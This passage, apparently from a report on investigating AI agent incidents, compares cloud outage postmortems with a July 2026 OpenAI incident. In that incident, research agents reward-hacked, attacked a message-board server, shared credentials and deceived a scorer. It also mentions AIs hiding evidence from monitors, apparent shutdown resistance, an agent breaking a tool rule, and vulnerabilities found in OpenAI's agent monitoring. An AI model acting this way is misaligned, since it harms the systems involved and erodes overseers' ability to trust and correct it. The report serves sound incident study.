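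A postmortem can avoid blaming the on-call engineer and still state what decision was made, what information it was based on, and who had the authority to decide otherwise.

### Two correct programs and an outdated check

On the night of October 19, 2025, a large part of Amazon Web Services (AWS), which rents out computing power, stopped working. According to the company's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption*, the trouble started in the programs that maintain the network address of DynamoDB, a database that many other AWS services depend on.

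1. A planner program regularly writes a new list of addresses, called a plan. Three enactor programs apply these plans independently, so that updates continue if one of them fails.
2. One enactor checked that its plan was newer than the one in force, then ran into unusual delays.
3. Meanwhile the planner wrote many newer plans, and a second enactor quickly applied one of them.
4. The first enactor reached the main DynamoDB address and replaced the new plan with its old one. Its check was out of date by then.
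5. The second enactor deleted plans much older than its own, including the one that the first had just installed. This left DynamoDB without any addresses.

Engineers call this a race condition, because the result depends on which program acts first. Each enactor worked as designed, so its own log could look normal. An investigator can see the fault only by comparing the two logs and knowing which plan each line refers to.

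This lesson also applies to agents. If every log line identifies the version of the message or summary it concerns, an investigator can see that P acted on the shortened report. The agents also relied on an outdated check. R looked at how the tables were used before 09:14, and E deleted them 18 minutes later. Even if the summary had been perfect, another job could have started using `orders_old` in between.

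The race that AWS calls the root cause explains how the outage began but not why it lasted so long. Engineers restored DynamoDB's addresses in under three hours, but customers could not launch new virtual servers normally until the following afternoon, about 14 hours after the outage began. The system that manages AWS's physical servers had lost track of many of them and fell further behind as it tried to catch up. AWS had no established procedure for that situation.

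### A wrong suspicion worth keeping

On November 18, 2025, websites that use Cloudflare, a company that delivers and protects web traffic, began to show errors. The company's postmortem, *Cloudflare outage on November 18, 2025*, traces the errors to a change in database permissions that made a query return duplicate rows. The results went into a file that helps distinguish people from bots. The file doubled in size, exceeded a fixed limit in the program that read it, and caused that program to crash.

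The errors came and went, which misled the engineers into suspecting a huge attack. Cloudflare made a new file every five minutes, and only some of its database servers had received the change, so some files were good and others bad. Cloudflare's status page then went down too. This was a coincidence, but because the page ran on entirely separate infrastructure, some engineers thought an attacker was targeting both. The team began focusing on the file about two hours after the errors began.

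Cloudflare's report includes the engineers' mistaken suspicion of an attack and the evidence that made it plausible. Without these details, readers would struggle to understand what the engineers were doing for those two hours, and would not learn that intermittent errors can look like an attack.

Investigators of agent incidents should write down each hypothesis, with its date and evidence, before more data arrives. Wijk and colleagues reported that they had misread PHASEONE, so later investigators can learn that a name can be mistaken for a project phase. Anthropic published a dated explanation of its own incidents in July, so readers could see in September exactly what the company had withdrawn. Written hypotheses are also a check on AI analysts, because an analyst told to look for an attack may be more likely to report one.

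### Tools that fail with the system

Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp went offline for about six hours on October 4, 2021. Santosh Janardhan, then Facebook's head of infrastructure, explained in *More details about the October 4 outage* (2021) that a maintenance command had accidentally disconnected the company's data centres from one another. A bug had kept a program from blocking the command. Facebook's name servers, which other computers use to find its services, then withdrew from the internet because they could no longer reach the data centres.

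The engineers could not log in remotely, and many of their usual diagnostic tools did not work without the name servers. They had to go to the data centres in person, where strict physical security slowed them down. The two outages of 2025 had milder versions of this problem. AWS had to repair some internal tools before recovery could continue, and Cloudflare's debugging programs used so much computing power collecting details of the errors that they slowed its network.

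A record of what agents did should likewise survive the failure it describes, but it is at greater risk because the agents can interfere with it. In October 2026, METR recommended treating the tools that record and display what a system is doing, known as observability tools, as security-critical infrastructure because AIs were starting to cover up evidence of misbehaviour. Later that month, METR reported that one of its employees and one from Redwood Research had spent three weeks testing OpenAI's monitoring of its internal agents and had found new vulnerabilities.

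In the message-board incident, the agents attacked the server that held their messages. When OpenAI took the server offline on July 5, it preserved the storage. If staff had wiped and restarted the server instead, they would probably have lost much of the evidence about the earlier boards.

### A tendency has no faulty line

AWS switched off the planner and enactors worldwide until it could fix the race condition. Its engineers can test the fix by forcing the same sequence of events and checking that the address remains. Reproducing a bug and then changing the faulty line also works for some agent failures.

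*If we had a misalignment warning shot* describes several cases in which unclear or incomplete instructions led a model to behave in ways that looked misaligned. In one experiment, a model seemed to resist being shut down while it solved maths problems because it was unsure whether the problems or the shutdown instruction took priority. The behaviour disappeared when researchers told it which did. In another, Gemini 3 Pro broke a rule to use only one tool after that tool had been corrupted. It stopped doing so once its instructions covered what to do if the tool did not work. The compaction instruction in the database incident had the same kind of fault.

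A model's disposition, its tendency to behave in a certain way across many situations, is harder to repair. OpenAI reviewed the training of the research model behind most of the July attack and found that the model had often been rewarded for cheating. For example, an agent that was supposed to recreate a software library found a way to copy the original instead, and training reinforced this. Cheating and probing of the surrounding systems both became more common over the training runs. In the run that OpenAI examined, the overall rate of unauthorised messages between agents stayed about the same, but serious cases, such as agents sharing data they were not meant to share, rose sharply.

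No single line of code contains such a tendency, and removing one bad training task would probably not remove it. *Open resources for investigating AI incidents*, an anonymous guide from AI Investigations, says that "findings are rates, not facts". Investigators can judge a repair only by how often the behaviour occurs afterwards, over a stated range of situations.

After the incident, OpenAI built a test of this kind. In preliminary experiments, attacks on surrounding infrastructure during ExploitGym could fall more than a hundredfold when a model ran with the instructions and harness of OpenAI's products. But the tendency to attack remains when someone runs the model without them, as OpenAI did in July. Even after a hundredfold reduction, a few agents among hundreds could still attack.

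### The conditions behind the July incident

OpenAI attributes the agents' behaviour to a rare combination of impossible tasks, persistence over long runs, and messages that drew other agents away from their goals. It has good evidence that the tasks were involved. No model had ever solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, or 22%, yet these made up 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to come up as a solved one:

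(0.93 / 198) / (0.07 / 700) ≈ 47.

However, this doesn't separate the effect of the tasks from the effect of persistence. Agents work longer on problems they cannot solve, and OpenAI found that the chance of joining the board could also rise with the amount of reasoning. Comparing agents after equal amounts of reasoning would help separate the two.

OpenAI's three conditions concern the tasks and the agents. A list of conditions for the whole incident should also include people's decisions. The last column below is a judgement, since nobody has rerun the incident.

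| Condition | What it contributed | Would the attack have happened without it? |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks that no model had solved | a reason to look for other ways to pass | perhaps, with far fewer agents |
| Training that rewarded cheating | a habit of probing nearby systems | unknown |
| Mistaken belief in a strict scorer | a reason to continue after obtaining the flags | probably not on this scale |
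| A server on which agents could leave messages | shared methods and credentials | probably not on this scale |
| Exposed Hugging Face tokens | an easy way in | perhaps, by another route |
| Decision on June 27 to let the run continue | the board's importance went unrecognised | perhaps not, if staff had closed the board for good |
| Little monitoring of reasoning in research runs | no alarm before the attack | probably not, if staff had acted on the alarm |

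The table omits the shared login because the July board worked without it. An investigator who had called the login the root cause in May would have recommended a repair that did not work.

### Models that mistake correlation for cause

Engineers now give part of this analysis to AI models. In *Can Claude Fix Itself?*, Palcuie (2026), a reliability engineer at Anthropic, rates Claude as superhuman at reading logs but finds that it still struggles to distinguish causation from correlation.

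A daily.dev summary of his talk gives an example in which Claude blamed a shortage of capacity for a problem caused by a broken KV cache, which stores intermediate results so that a model doesn't have to process the same text again. The two problems can look alike because servers without a working cache do more work for the same number of users, but buying more servers would not have fixed the cache. Claude's postmortems were readable but shallow and missed the real causes, and it lacked the knowledge that engineers build up over years with a system. It did catch a case of fraud that people would otherwise have missed.

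Anthropic's *Claude on call* is more positive. About 44 tests on a new service did not run, and Claude found that they had disappeared when someone switched on a software feature that morning. This was also a correlation in time, but an engineer can check this one in a minute by switching the feature off again.

Checking a proposed cause of an agent incident usually takes dozens of reruns, so a plausible explanation is more likely to go untested. An AI-written postmortem should therefore mark which causes someone has tested. Newer models may do better than the ones Palcuie used.

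### Who should investigate

Companies usually write their own postmortems because they have the logs and know the system. They also decide whether to publish anything. AI Investigations, last reviewed in June 2026, collects public AI incidents, and none of them had a formal, published investigation at that time.

A week after OpenAI disclosed the July incident, METR published a proposal, *How independent researchers could investigate AI propensities after misalignment incidents* (summarised in The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*). Under it, companies would log misalignment incidents systematically, and independent researchers would lead or closely review the investigation of the worst ones. Investigators would ask how the misbehaviour unfolded, whether agents deceived people or colluded, and whether the agents would have done something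 worse in other circumstances. They would also trace the behaviour back to training and judge whether the company's remedies address its causes. METR had already documented 44 incidents at four companies in which agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions.

METR wants investigators to be able to run every model involved, read complete transcripts, interview staff, and search the training data for similar behaviour. Ideally, someone would also retrain models without parts of the data to see what changes. A full investigation could take weeks or months. The researchers who went to OpenAI over the following weeks got only part of this access.

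Preparing for an outside review can uncover incidents. Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts for cases in which Claude had broken into real systems, and found three. In August, while assembling transcripts to share with METR, it noticed a set that the search had missed, which contained a fourth incident, from January 2026.

Dehghantanha and Homayoun imagine a regulator without special powers investigating their fraudulent financial assistant. The regulator sees only what the assistant did and has to experiment on a substitute model, so it can draw only much less confident conclusions than the provider could. Providers have no standard procedure for giving a regulator more access.

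### The comparison with air accidents

Arnold and Llerena, two experts quoted by Common Dreams, want a federal body that could compel AI companies to hand over documents and testify. As far as they know, everyone who examined the July incident did so with OpenAI's consent. Hugging Face had reported it to law enforcement, but in their view no agency has both the mandate and the expertise to investigate it. They compare the incident to plane crashes but accept that it was less severe.

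The US National Transportation Safety Board investigates air accidents. It can demand evidence, is separate from the aviation regulator, and does not decide legal liability. Airlines and manufacturers contribute technical experts, but the board writes the conclusions. US law keeps those conclusions out of lawsuits for damages, which makes it safer for companies to cooperate.

The comparison works well for independence and legal powers but less well for secrecy, because an explanation of how a model acquired a tendency is likely to reveal how the company trains its models. A related dispute arose over METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which studied how far AI was speeding up the company's research. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, to keep it from other developers. METR could still publish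 its main conclusions and a table of the evidence it could and could not discuss. A public investigator could see more but would face the same problem when publishing.

Liability is the companies' other concern. OpenAI's lawyers worked with it on its response, and OpenAI says CrowdStrike was one of the experts retained to assist those lawyers. US companies often hire investigators through lawyers because this can make the findings harder to obtain in court. OpenAI does not give this as its reason, but the arrangement could discourage a frank postmortem. Protection like that for air-accident reports would reduce the problem, but it would also make the findings harder for victims to use.

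So far, the US Congress has mostly asked questions. Senator Blumenthal asked OpenAI in a letter (2026) whether it had restricted any information for METR and Redwood. IAPP reports that Senator Hawley, whose subcommittee planned its own investigation, sent OpenAI 16 questions. At that subcommittee's hearing on September 30, METR's president, Chris Painter, stressed that policymakers need reliable facts about what people have observed from AI systems (*Chris Painter's testimony to the U.S. Senate on AI agent incidents*, 2026). A House bill described by Reuters (2026) would require independent security audits of the most powerful models. Audits could prevent some incidents, but they can't replace investigations of those that occur.

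### What companies must report

As of late 2026, Article 55 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents and possible remedies without undue delay. The duty took effect in August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to enforce it since August 2026. A voluntary code of practice gives the details, including deadlines that depend on the harm. Ezell and colleagues complained in 2025 that a draft of the code called for root cause analysis without explaining how to do it. The final code still calls for this analysis but leaves the method to the company.

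Article 73 of the Act has separate rules for high-risk systems. Under one of them, a provider may not alter the system before informing the authorities if the change could affect a later assessment of the incident's causes. This rule will have little practical effect until the postponed rules for high-risk systems apply.

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, gives developers of the most advanced models 15 days to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's emergency office. Three of the four kinds of incident it lists involve death, injury or catastrophic harm, none of which occurred in July. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. The July agents tried to deceive an automated scorer, but whether that meets the definition is debatable.

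Neither law requires an independent investigation or a public report. The reports California receives are exempt from public-records requests, and from 2027 the state's emergency office will publish only an anonymised annual summary.
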